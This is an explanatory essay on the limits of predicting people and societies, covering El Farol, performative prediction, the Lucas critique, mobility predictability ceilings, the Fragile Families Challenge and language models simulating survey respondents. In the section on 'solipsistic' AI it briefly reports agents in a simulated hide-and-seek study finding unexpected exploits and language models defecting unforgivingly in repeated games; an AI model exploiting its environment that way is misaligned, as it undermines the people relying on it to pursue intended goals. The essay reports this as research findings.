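Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated the difficulty with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, and they enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult each other, and they know only the past attendance. They therefore go if they expect fewer than 60 people and stay home if they expect more.

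Suppose everyone trusts the same forecast. If it is 45, all 100 people go, and if it is 75, nobody does. Any forecast below 60 is too low by more than 40 people, and any forecast above 60 is too high by more than 60. A better forecasting method would not help if everybody used it. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, an introduction to Arthur's paper, Kets concludes that attendance can reach a stationary state only if people keep forecasting differently from one another.

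Arthur simulated such a population. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the same as five weeks ago" and "the trend over the last eight weeks", and gave each simulated person a random handful of them. If 35 people came last week and 76 came five weeks ago, someone using the first rule will go and someone using the second will stay at home. Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far, and updated the accuracy of all their rules after every evening.

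Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, about 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60 per cent forecast fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur explains the balance by supposing that 70 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 for a long time. Only about 30 people would then turn up, which would improve the record of rules that forecast about 30, and people who switched to those rules would start going again. Regular cycles disappeared for a similar reason. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed away.

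The average was therefore easy to predict, but the people involved could not easily predict attendance on a particular Thursday. Nothing in the simulation was random once Arthur had assigned the rules and set the starting history, so an observer with a copy of the program could have predicted every week exactly, provided that nobody in the simulation saw the prediction.

The result depends on the rules covering a reasonable range. If every rule forecast fewer than 60 people, all 100 would go every week. A simulation published in 1999, in which each person's rules evolved by variation and selection, showed no tendency to settle into a long-term equilibrium, although Arthur had expected more intelligent rules to make no qualitative difference. Agents do not need to be intelligent for attendance to average near 60. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that even agents acting as simple automata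 can organise themselves around the bar's capacity.

### Forecasts that come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work, give a simple version of their proof. Let *f* be the published forecast and *R*(*f*) the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if

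*R*(*f*) = *f*

If *R* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one such forecast must exist. On a graph, the curve of *R* starts on or above the diagonal line where outcome equals forecast, and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the line at least once.

Suppose people are less inclined to vote when they expect a high turnout, and that a turnout forecast of *f* produces an actual turnout of 0.7 − 0.4*f*. A forecast of 70 per cent would produce a turnout of 42 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be exactly right, since 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

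A forecaster who did not know the formula might try to find this value by publishing each turnout as the next forecast. Each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by −0.4, so the forecasts soon converge. If people reacted more strongly, and turnout were 1.1 − 1.2*f*, a forecast of 0.5 would still come true, but each correction would overshoot by more than the last:

| Round | Forecast if turnout is 0.7 − 0.4*f* | Forecast if turnout is 1.1 − 1.2*f* |
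|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Since turnout must stay between 0 and 1, the forecasts in the last column end up alternating between those two values. In general, this procedure fails when the slope of *R* at the self-consistent forecast is steeper than minus one. A forecaster could still succeed by moving only halfway towards each new result. In the strong-reaction case, the forecast would go from 0.60 to 0.49 and then to about 0.50.

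The crowd at El Farol breaks the continuity condition because all 100 people change their minds at the same forecast. Voter turnout is never strictly continuous either, since it is a whole number of people. But if voters each change their minds at a different forecast, some forecast for an electorate of a million will be right to within about one vote. Only if many voters change their minds at the same forecast can every forecast be far off.

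Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know *R*, and therefore how far people will believe the forecast. His model drops this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each error. Some people in the model are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Others are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if the forecaster could have made a correct private one. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately.

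Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning has the same problem when people use a model's predictions to make decisions. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, called a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The model itself then causes a distribution shift.

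To describe this mathematically, they let the distribution of the data depend on the model in use. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that results from deploying it. With ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) as the size of the model's error on a case *Z*, the average error after deployment, which they call the performative risk, is

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

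A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it has produced. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model again, but a different model might have changed the world in a way that allowed smaller errors.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between stable and optimal predictions. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + *θX*, while the true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, where the last term is the forecast's influence. If the model minimises squared error, the stable value of *θ* is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal value is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

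When *μ* = *ε* = 0.2 and *X* = +1, the stable model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and heads then comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, but heads then comes up only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use *learning* for the ordinary way of reducing error and *steering* for changing the data to make them easier to predict.

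Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data move when the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
- Curvature, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the loss function. A sharply curved function makes the best model change less when the data change.
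- Smoothness, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss function changes with the data or the parameters.

If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the turnout example, *γ* and *β* are both 2 for a forecaster who minimises squared error, so the condition is *ε* < 1. The sensitivity *ε* is the size of the slope, which was 0.4 in the case that converged and 1.2 in the case that did not. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is removed.

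These results assume that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The El Farol crowd violates this assumption because its response to a forecast depends on which rules have worked recently. The 2020 paper tested retraining on real credit data, but it used a formula to simulate how loan applicants would react to the bank's model.

### Stable forecasts that say little

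Later work has removed some of the conditions by allowing the forecaster to randomise. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms nevertheless converges to stability, no matter how the data respond. These algorithms have "sublinear regret", meaning that their average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

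Here, stability is a property of a mixture of models, from which the forecaster draws one at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Zeros and ones would then occur equally often, and the average squared error would be about 0.26. No fixed forecast could do better than 0.25 on the same data. But the mixture is hardly useful, because the outcome is always 1 after a forecast of 0.49 and 0 after a forecast of 0.51.

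Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a similar result for *calibration*, the match between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies. If forecasts affect outcomes but not the information used to make them, there are always randomised forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests, even if people's responses to them change abruptly. In many cases, finding these forecasts takes no more data or computation than ordinary learning. However, a forecast can pass these tests without explaining any of the variation in outcomes.

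A bank run shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of a run always equals the published probability. A forecast of 50 per cent would be perfectly calibrated and as uninformative as possible. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would also be calibrated and would never be wrong, but the bank would survive the first and fail after the second. The forecaster's accuracy record would not show which was better for the bank's customers.

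*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) studies when to deploy an updated model. Deploying after every new case may change the data too much for learning to converge, but never deploying updates prevents the model from reaching a stable point. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for approximately stable mixtures that require few deployments, because a new deployment often costs far more than collecting extra data.

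How strongly people respond to a prediction has to be measured case by case. In 2024 Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt reported an experiment in which a browser extension randomly rearranged search results, which let them measure how much the ranking itself changes what people click on. In other cases the influence may be weak. In 2023 Perdomo and others evaluated a system that warned Wisconsin schools which pupils might drop out. They found that it ranked pupils' risks accurately and may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data could not rule out that it had no effect. In a 1971 voting experiment, poll results alone were not enough to make people switch to the leader or the underdog.

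### The Lucas critique

People can also invalidate a model by responding to a policy that officials based on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The comparisons were valid only if relations estimated from past data still held under a new policy. Lucas said that many of these relations depended on people's expectations, which would change when the policy changed.

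A simplified economy shows the problem. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has varied around 2 per cent, and people have expected 2 per cent. An economist who plots the data will find the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

and may tell the government that 6 per cent inflation would reduce unemployment to 3 per cent. It would do so while people still expected 2 per cent. Once they expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and the higher inflation has bought nothing.

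The critique applies if the relation depends on expectations and people notice that the policy has changed. It gives no estimate of how quickly they will notice or how far the relation will move, and the old line may still predict well enough if the policy change is small or brief. Many economists responded by building models from people's preferences and constraints, which they hoped a new policy would leave unchanged. Such a model avoids the problem only if it describes those preferences and constraints correctly.

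### Learning to predict each other

In Lucas's argument a government acts and the public responds, whereas in a game every player does both. Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If players could learn to predict each other, one might expect them to reach an equilibrium, after which an outsider could predict their strategies too.

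Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other's behavior. They used a repeated game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young altered the payoffs by small random amounts, so that neither player knew exactly what the other stood to gain.

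A rational player who has forecast his opponent's next move nearly always has one best reply. If she can predict that reply, she will choose the move that beats it, and his forecast will be wrong. Both players' forecasts can be right only if each randomises in exactly the proportions that leave the other indifferent between moves, and players who do not know each other's payoffs have no reliable way to find those proportions. Whatever learning rules they use, some of their forecasts remain substantially wrong for a positive share of the time.

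The proof requires exact rationality, private payoffs and a game of this competitive type. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who choose almost the best reply, and replace their theory of the opponent when it fails a statistical test, can stay close to equilibrium most of the time. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) shows that if all players act on the same public predictions, and these satisfy a weak form of calibration, the long-run frequencies of their moves converge to a mixture of Nash equilibria, although play need not settle on any one of them.

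In 2013, Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer simulated players learning more complicated two-player games, with many possible moves and random payoffs. The players gradually came to favour moves that would have had high payoffs in the past. If they forgot old results quickly, they settled into a single pattern of play. Players with long memories whose interests mostly coincided settled into one of a very large number of patterns, depending on the starting conditions. If these players' interests conflicted, their strategies often never settled and varied chaotically, in so many dimensions that play was effectively random.

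In the chaotic cases, even someone who knew the players' learning rule exactly could make only short-term forecasts, because errors grow as they do in any chaotic system. Galla and Farmer studied simulated players who used one family of learning rules in randomly generated games. They showed that learning can itself produce unpredictability, but not how often people's learning does so.

### A system that contains its own predictor

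Suppose a computer must display at 11.59 whether a lamp will be on at noon, and an engineer has wired the lamp to do the opposite of what the display shows. The computer cannot display the right answer, however fast it is and however much information it has about the circuit. A person who reads the display can still predict what the lamp will do, and so can a second computer whose answer does not affect the lamp.

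If the display can show a probability, the lamp's wiring determines whether any forecast can be correct. If the lamp comes on with probability 1 − *p* when the display shows *p*, a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* uses a similar model for an AI "oracle", a system whose predictions may change the world. The oracle's belief about an event is a function of the prediction it gives, and a prediction is a fixed point if it equals the resulting belief. A lamp that comes on whenever the display shows less than 50 per cent, and stays off otherwise, has no fixed point.

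The physicist David Wolpert proved more general limits of this kind in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). He defined an inference device as anything that can be set up to address a question and then gives a yes-or-no answer. This definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, and it does not depend on any particular laws of physics. He showed that no device can correctly infer the opposite of its own answer, which is the lamp problem in abstract form.

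Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if every setting of one is compatible with every setting of the other. If device A can infer device B, some setting of A makes A's answer always agree with B's. If B can infer A, some setting of B makes B's answer always the opposite of A's. Because these settings are compatible, both devices could have them at once, but then their answers would have to both agree and disagree, which is impossible.

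The theorem rules out two independent predictors that are both infallible about each other. It still allows one to infer the other, and both to be right most of the time. Two chess players, for example, can often guess each other's next move.

### Can prediction replace cooperation?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply several of these ideas to advanced AI. They call an AI system "solipsistic" if its designers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback and other agents as objects to predict. Such a system may do well on fixed data and tests but badly after deployment, when people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that predicting those agents cannot replace cooperation, by which they mean a society's process for selecting good equilibria and avoiding bad ones.

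They name three obstacles to prediction. A new system creates situations that have no precedent in the data, other agents respond to the fact that something is predicting them, and the number of possible combinations of behaviour is too large to model. They also describe a "self-undermining property", by which a system that exploits past patterns more aggressively gives others a stronger reason to change them. Let *J* be the system's performance after deployment, *θ* its parameters and *π*ⱼ the strategy of another agent *j*. The effect of changing *θ* in the direction that improves performance in training is then

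d*J*/d*θ* = ∂*J*/∂*θ* + Σⱼ (∂*J*/∂*π*ⱼ)(d*π*ⱼ/d*θ*)

The first term on the right is the gain if nobody else adapts, and the sum is the effect of everyone else's adaptation. Trivedi and colleagues prove that performance falls if the adaptation harms the system and is strong enough. The result is correct but follows almost directly from the assumptions. Whether adaptation is usually harmful and strong is an empirical question, and their own examples differ on it.

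Some of the examples fit well. In a cited analysis of electricity grids, many automated devices respond to the same price and switch on and then off together, much like a crowd at El Farol with a shared forecast. Search engines and spammers have adapted to each other for decades. But predictive text made people's writing more uniform, which should make it easier to predict. Price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted for days, although traders could profit from them, so a pattern does not always disappear soon after someone can exploit it.

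One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict the adaptations too. Trivedi and colleagues reply that modelling an opponent who is modelling you leads to a regress that has to stop somewhere. The regress is not always an obstacle. In the turnout example, it is the series 0.60, 0.46, 0.52 and so on, and a forecaster who knows how turnout responds to the forecast can solve one equation to find 0.5 directly. However, nobody can solve that equation for a response that has never been observed, and if several forecasts would come true, the equation does not determine which equilibrium people will reach. The argument from novelty is therefore stronger than the argument from regress, especially for the first large deployment of a new kind of system. The novelty argument weakens as the system gains experience, unless the other agents keep changing in new ways.

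Trivedi and colleagues also argue that greater capability makes the problem worse. Part of their evidence on AI systems is that language models from the GPT-4 generation defected and retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games, and that agents in a 2020 study of simulated hide-and-seek kept finding unexpected exploits. These results are too limited to show how the failures change with capability, or whether current systems share them.

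Their remaining argument is about legitimacy, and it would apply even if prediction were perfect. People in an open society expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them, and an accurate forecast of what they would accept does not let them do that. This is a good reason not to let an AI decide from prediction alone, but it does not show that a powerful system would fail if it ignored the objection.

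Cooperation can make prediction easier. If El Farol sold 59 tickets for each Thursday, people would no longer need to guess what the others would do, and even a simple forecast of attendance would be nearly right. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want AI developers to treat institutions, such as bidding rules and reputation systems, as part of the design. An AI system that helped write such rules would still need some ability to predict, because it would have to judge which rules the other participants would accept and follow.

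## How well models have predicted people and societies

Theory shows that people can be hard to predict, but not how hard they are to predict in practice. Researchers measure this by comparing forecasts with what happened. To interpret a forecaster's score, they also need the score of a simple rule that anyone could have used and, ideally, an estimate of the best possible score. Much of the work on best possible scores concerns people's movements, which mobile phones record in great detail.

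### From uncertainty to a ceiling

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If outcome *j* has probability *p*ⱼ, the entropy is

−Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely places has 6 bits. For a sequence, such as someone's location each hour, the *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next item given all the earlier ones. Someone who strictly alternates between home and office has an entropy rate of 0, even though the two places are equally common.

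*Fano's inequality* converts this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes and the most likely one has probability Π. The uncertainty is greatest when the other *N* − 1 outcomes are equally likely, so the entropy cannot exceed

F(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

The first two terms together give the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the last term adds the uncertainty about which other outcome occurs if it is wrong. F falls as Π rises from 1/*N* to 1, so if the entropy rate is *S*, the average accuracy can be at most the value of Π for which F(Π) = *S*.

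With two outcomes the last term disappears, because log₂ 1 = 0. If 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, the limit is about 89 per cent, since

−0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11 ≈ 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5

The best achievable accuracy may be lower than this. If every second step in a sequence is certain and the steps in between are fair coin tosses, the average uncertainty is also 0.5 bits, but nobody can predict more than 75 per cent of the steps correctly in the long run.

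Researchers have to estimate the entropy rate from a limited record, often with a method from Lempel–Ziv file compression. For each position in the record, they find the shortest stretch starting there that has not appeared before. People with regular habits repeat themselves, so these stretches are long. The estimate is log₂ *n* divided by the average length of a stretch, where *n* is the length of the record. For 1,024 hours, log₂ *n* is 10, and an average stretch of 12.5 hours gives an entropy rate of 0.8 bits.

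### Where will a phone be next?

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) applied this method to three months of records from 45,000 mobile-phone users. It divided the time into hours and recorded each user's location as the nearest phone tower, which served about 3 square kilometres on average. If a typical user had moved at random among the towers they visited, their entropy would have been about 6 bits, but the estimated entropy rate was only 0.8. By Fano's formula, this gives a ceiling on predictive accuracy of about 93 per cent. The ceiling was much the same for people who stayed within 10 kilometres and people who regularly covered hundreds.

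Song and colleagues called this figure a "fundamental limit" for each individual, but it depends heavily on the question. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, point out that hourly forecasts combine two questions: how long someone will stay, and where they will go next. They separated the two using location data from 604 participants in a study of Copenhagen students:

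| Study | Question | Accuracy of a simple rule | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Near which tower will the user be in the next hour? | 70% (the user's usual place at that hour of the week) | 93% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | In which 1.7-kilometre square will the person be in the next hour? | 88% (the same square as now) | 96% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Which place will the person visit next? | 40% (the place that most often follows the current one) | 71% |

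Hourly forecasts succeed mostly because people stay where they are. Predicting where someone will go next is harder, partly because people keep trying new places. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2018), in *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, found that 20 to 25 per cent of moves were to places the person had not visited before. A method that chooses only among places the person has already visited gets all of those moves wrong.

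The ceiling on accuracy also depends on how researchers record the data. Larger areas raise it, though a map with only one area would make every forecast correct but useless. Longer time intervals lower it, because people have more time to move. The ceiling also depends on how many places a person could go next. Song and colleagues counted every place in a user's history, including those too far away to reach in the time available. Xu, Bi and colleagues describe a later correction that counted only places within reach and lowered some ceilings by more than 30 per cent.

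Mistakes in the calculation can have effects just as large. Xu, Yin and colleagues noticed in *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) that the 2010 paper did not state which logarithm to use in the entropy estimate. Some later researchers used natural logarithms for the estimate and base-2 logarithms in Fano's formula, which makes the entropy about 31 per cent too small and the ceiling too high. For predictions of whom 22 people at a Bucharest university would meet next, correcting the mismatch lowered the average ceiling from 63 to 39 per cent.

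Other estimates have been too low. *Approaching the Limit of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Lu, Wetter and colleagues, 2013) estimated a ceiling of 88 per cent for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, but its own simple models were right 95 per cent of the time for one group of trajectories. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019), neural networks with a form of memory exceeded the ceilings estimated for the same data. No method can beat a true ceiling in the long run, so the estimates must have been wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the error to the compression method, which they think misses connections between distant parts of a person's record and so overstates the uncertainty.

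The true ceiling on predictability cannot be observed in real data, so *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests methods of estimating it indirectly. It disturbs the same location data by increasing amounts and checks whether each method's estimate falls as prediction becomes harder. In the paper's definition, the ceiling depends jointly on the process, the information available and how it is represented. A phone company's ceiling for predicting a customer's movements therefore does not apply to her employer, who may know her travel plans.

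### The Fragile Families Challenge

Most social outcomes lack a long record of repeated behaviour from which to estimate an entropy rate. Researchers can instead give many people the same prediction task and see how well the best of them do. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. The study's researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and observed their homes.

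The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grade point average
- the child's grit, meaning perseverance
- whether the household had been evicted
- the household's material hardship
- whether the child's main carer had been laid off
- whether that carer had taken part in job training

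Participants received the outcomes for half the families and used them to build their models. The organisers kept the rest for testing, and nobody saw the final test cases until the challenge was over. A total of 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning.

The score compared each team's squared errors with those of someone who predicted the average for every family:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

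Here *y*ᵢ is the true outcome for family *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ the prediction, and *ȳ* the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grade point average, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, these scores mean typical errors only about 11 per cent and 2.5 per cent smaller, respectively, than those from predicting the average for every family.

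The organisers also built a benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all the teams predicted well for families near the average and badly for the same unusual families, such as those of children with very high or very low grades.

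The result is strong evidence that a better algorithm would not have made these data highly predictive, but weaker evidence that life outcomes in general are hard to predict. The outcomes were self-reported, the data left out genetic and geographic information for privacy, and there were three times as many variables as families, which makes weak patterns hard to learn. Six years also separated the last background interviews from the outcomes. To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 carefully selected families at length.

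A model with a low *R*² can also be useful, especially for rare events. Suppose that half of all families have a 2 per cent risk of eviction and the other half a 10 per cent risk. A model that gave every family's exact risk would have an *R*² of only 0.03, because most families in the high-risk half are never evicted. A housing charity could still use the model to decide which families to help, since the second group's risk is five times as high. But a court or child-protection agency that used it to forecast what would happen to a particular family would usually be wrong about the families it singled out.

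Salganik and colleagues note that researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, and ask how so much apparent understanding could produce such poor predictions. One answer is that the articles mostly describe groups and causes. A finding that eviction harms children's schooling on average may be correct even if it hardly narrows the range of grades a particular child might get.

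### Missing information or chance?

The Challenge could not show how much of the error came from missing information and how much from chance events that no earlier measurement could have captured. In 2016 Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and others tried to separate the two for posts on Twitter. They wanted to predict the size of a *cascade*, the chain of reposts that follows an original post. If *Y* is the size of the cascade and *X* is everything the forecaster knows when the post appears, the variation in size has two parts:

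Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first part is the variation between posts that *X* can explain, and the second is the variation that remains among posts with the same *X*. The highest possible *R*² is the first part's share of the total. More information can move variation from the second part to the first, but some may stay in the second even for someone who knows everything relevant at the start.

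With detailed data on users, content and past performance, the best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size. Real data could not show whether the rest was due to chance, because each post spreads only once. Martin and the others therefore simulated a network similar to Twitter, where they could release the same post repeatedly and measure how much its success varied, much as the Music Lab experiment did with songs.

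In the simulation, high accuracy was possible in theory, but only if posts differed very little in quality and the forecaster knew that quality perfectly. Even a small error in judging quality sharply lowered the maximum accuracy. Martin and his colleagues concluded that realistic limits were not far from the accuracy they had achieved on Twitter. That conclusion depends on how closely the simulated network resembles the real one, but the comparison shows that chance and missing information reinforce each other, because a small mistake about a post's appeal matters more when early success brings a post further success.

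Forecasts improve once a cascade has started, because the early reposts reflect some of the chance events that nobody could have known beforehand. In 2014 Justin Cheng and others studied photos shared on Facebook and tried to predict whether a cascade that had reached a certain size would double. Their method was right nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

### The record of agent-based models

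Agent-based models, which Casti hoped would serve as laboratories for social science, have produced fewer tested forecasts, and many were never designed to forecast. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a simple simulation that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if residents have only mild preferences about their neighbours. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, consider this a good counterexample to the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. But nothing in Schelling's model corresponded to a measured quantity in a real city, and they warn against later using such a model for prediction.

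Edmonds and Gershenson describe successful prediction of policy matters as "hard, rare", and the product of very specific models refined over long periods. They warn that a repeatedly adjusted model, like Ptolemy's, may fail when the situation changes. They tell officials who want a forecast "however rough" that a random one would meet that description. A serious forecast should at least do better than predicting "no change" or "the same as last time".

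Researchers who model social systems have had trouble collecting evidence of successful predictions. Organisers had to cancel a competition to predict the 2018 Swedish general election. Bruce Edmonds and others then published an open call in the *Review of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* for documented examples of models that had predicted useful aspects of complex social systems. The debate continued there during the COVID-19 pandemic, with some modellers urging colleagues to avoid the word "prediction" and others suggesting ways to express forecasts under deep uncertainty. Even a long list of successes would not give a success rate, because people seldom publish forecasts that failed.

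Some better-documented cases come from economics. In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and others published an agent-based model of the Austrian economy, with millions of simulated households and firms. It forecast quantities such as national output about as well as standard statistical and economic models. That was an achievement for an agent-based model, but it also means that simulating every household gave no large advantage in forecasting those totals. The detailed model may be more useful for questions that the standard ones cannot address, such as how a shock affects one industry.

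In May 2020 Anton Pichler and others used a related model, which simulated industries, their suppliers and their stocks, to forecast the effect of the first COVID-19 lockdown on the UK economy. They predicted that output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the actual fall was 22.1 per cent, and the median forecast from other institutions was 16.6 per cent. Although the lockdown was unprecedented, the modellers knew which industries had closed and which ones supplied them. This was one forecast of one total, so its accuracy may partly be luck.

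### Language models in place of people

An agent-based modeller has to write rules for the simulated people. With a language model, a researcher can instead describe a person and ask how that person would respond, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and others tested this on 1,052 Americans. They interviewed each person for about two hours, gave the transcript to a language model, and asked the model to answer a large social survey as that person would.

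The model chose the person's own answer about 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their answers. To allow for this inconsistency, the researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85 per cent. On the same scale, a model given only each person's demographic details scored 71 per cent, so the interviews helped. But much of the accuracy did not depend on information about the individual. If 80 per cent of people give the same answer to a question, someone who always predicts that answer will be right 80 per cent of the time.

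A larger set of tests in 2025 gave less encouraging results for individuals. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and others built "digital twins", language models given a person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. They ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped to predict how people differed from one another, but did not substantially improve predictions of their exact answers or of the average answer. The twins also varied less than the people, so a researcher who relied on them would have underestimated disagreement.

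Language models have done better at predicting the average effects of experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and others asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants in total. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so memory of the results cannot explain it. However, a high correlation shows only that larger predicted effects tended to go with larger real ones. A model that predicted every effect at twice its true size would still have a perfect correlation.

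Models have had mixed results predicting people's choices in unfamiliar situations. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models in nearly every experiment, and it still worked when the researchers changed the story or structure of some tasks. The same year, Yuan Gao and others tested language models on a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 more, so each has to guess how far ahead the other is thinking. Nearly all the models and methods Gao's team tried failed to reproduce the spread of people's choices.

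Newer language models may do better than the models in these tests. They would need the same comparisons, including one against a model that knows nothing about the individual, before anyone could use them in place of the people they represent.

### Individuals, averages and new conditions

Across these studies, models best predict routine behaviour over short periods, when a simple rule such as "the same as now" already accounts for most of the accuracy. Individual departures from routine, such as a trip to a new place, an eviction or a post that suddenly spreads, are much harder to predict. More detailed data and more elaborate models have usually improved on a good simple baseline, but often not by much.

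Averages and totals are easier to predict than individual outcomes because individual surprises partly cancel. In the eviction example, a model with the correct risks would be of little use for predicting what happens to any one family. But among 1,000 such families, the expected number of evictions would be 60, and the actual number would fall between about 45 and 75 in roughly 95 per cent of cases. That range assumes that the evictions are independent. If a recession raises every family's risk at once, the resulting errors do not cancel, and including more families does not remove them.

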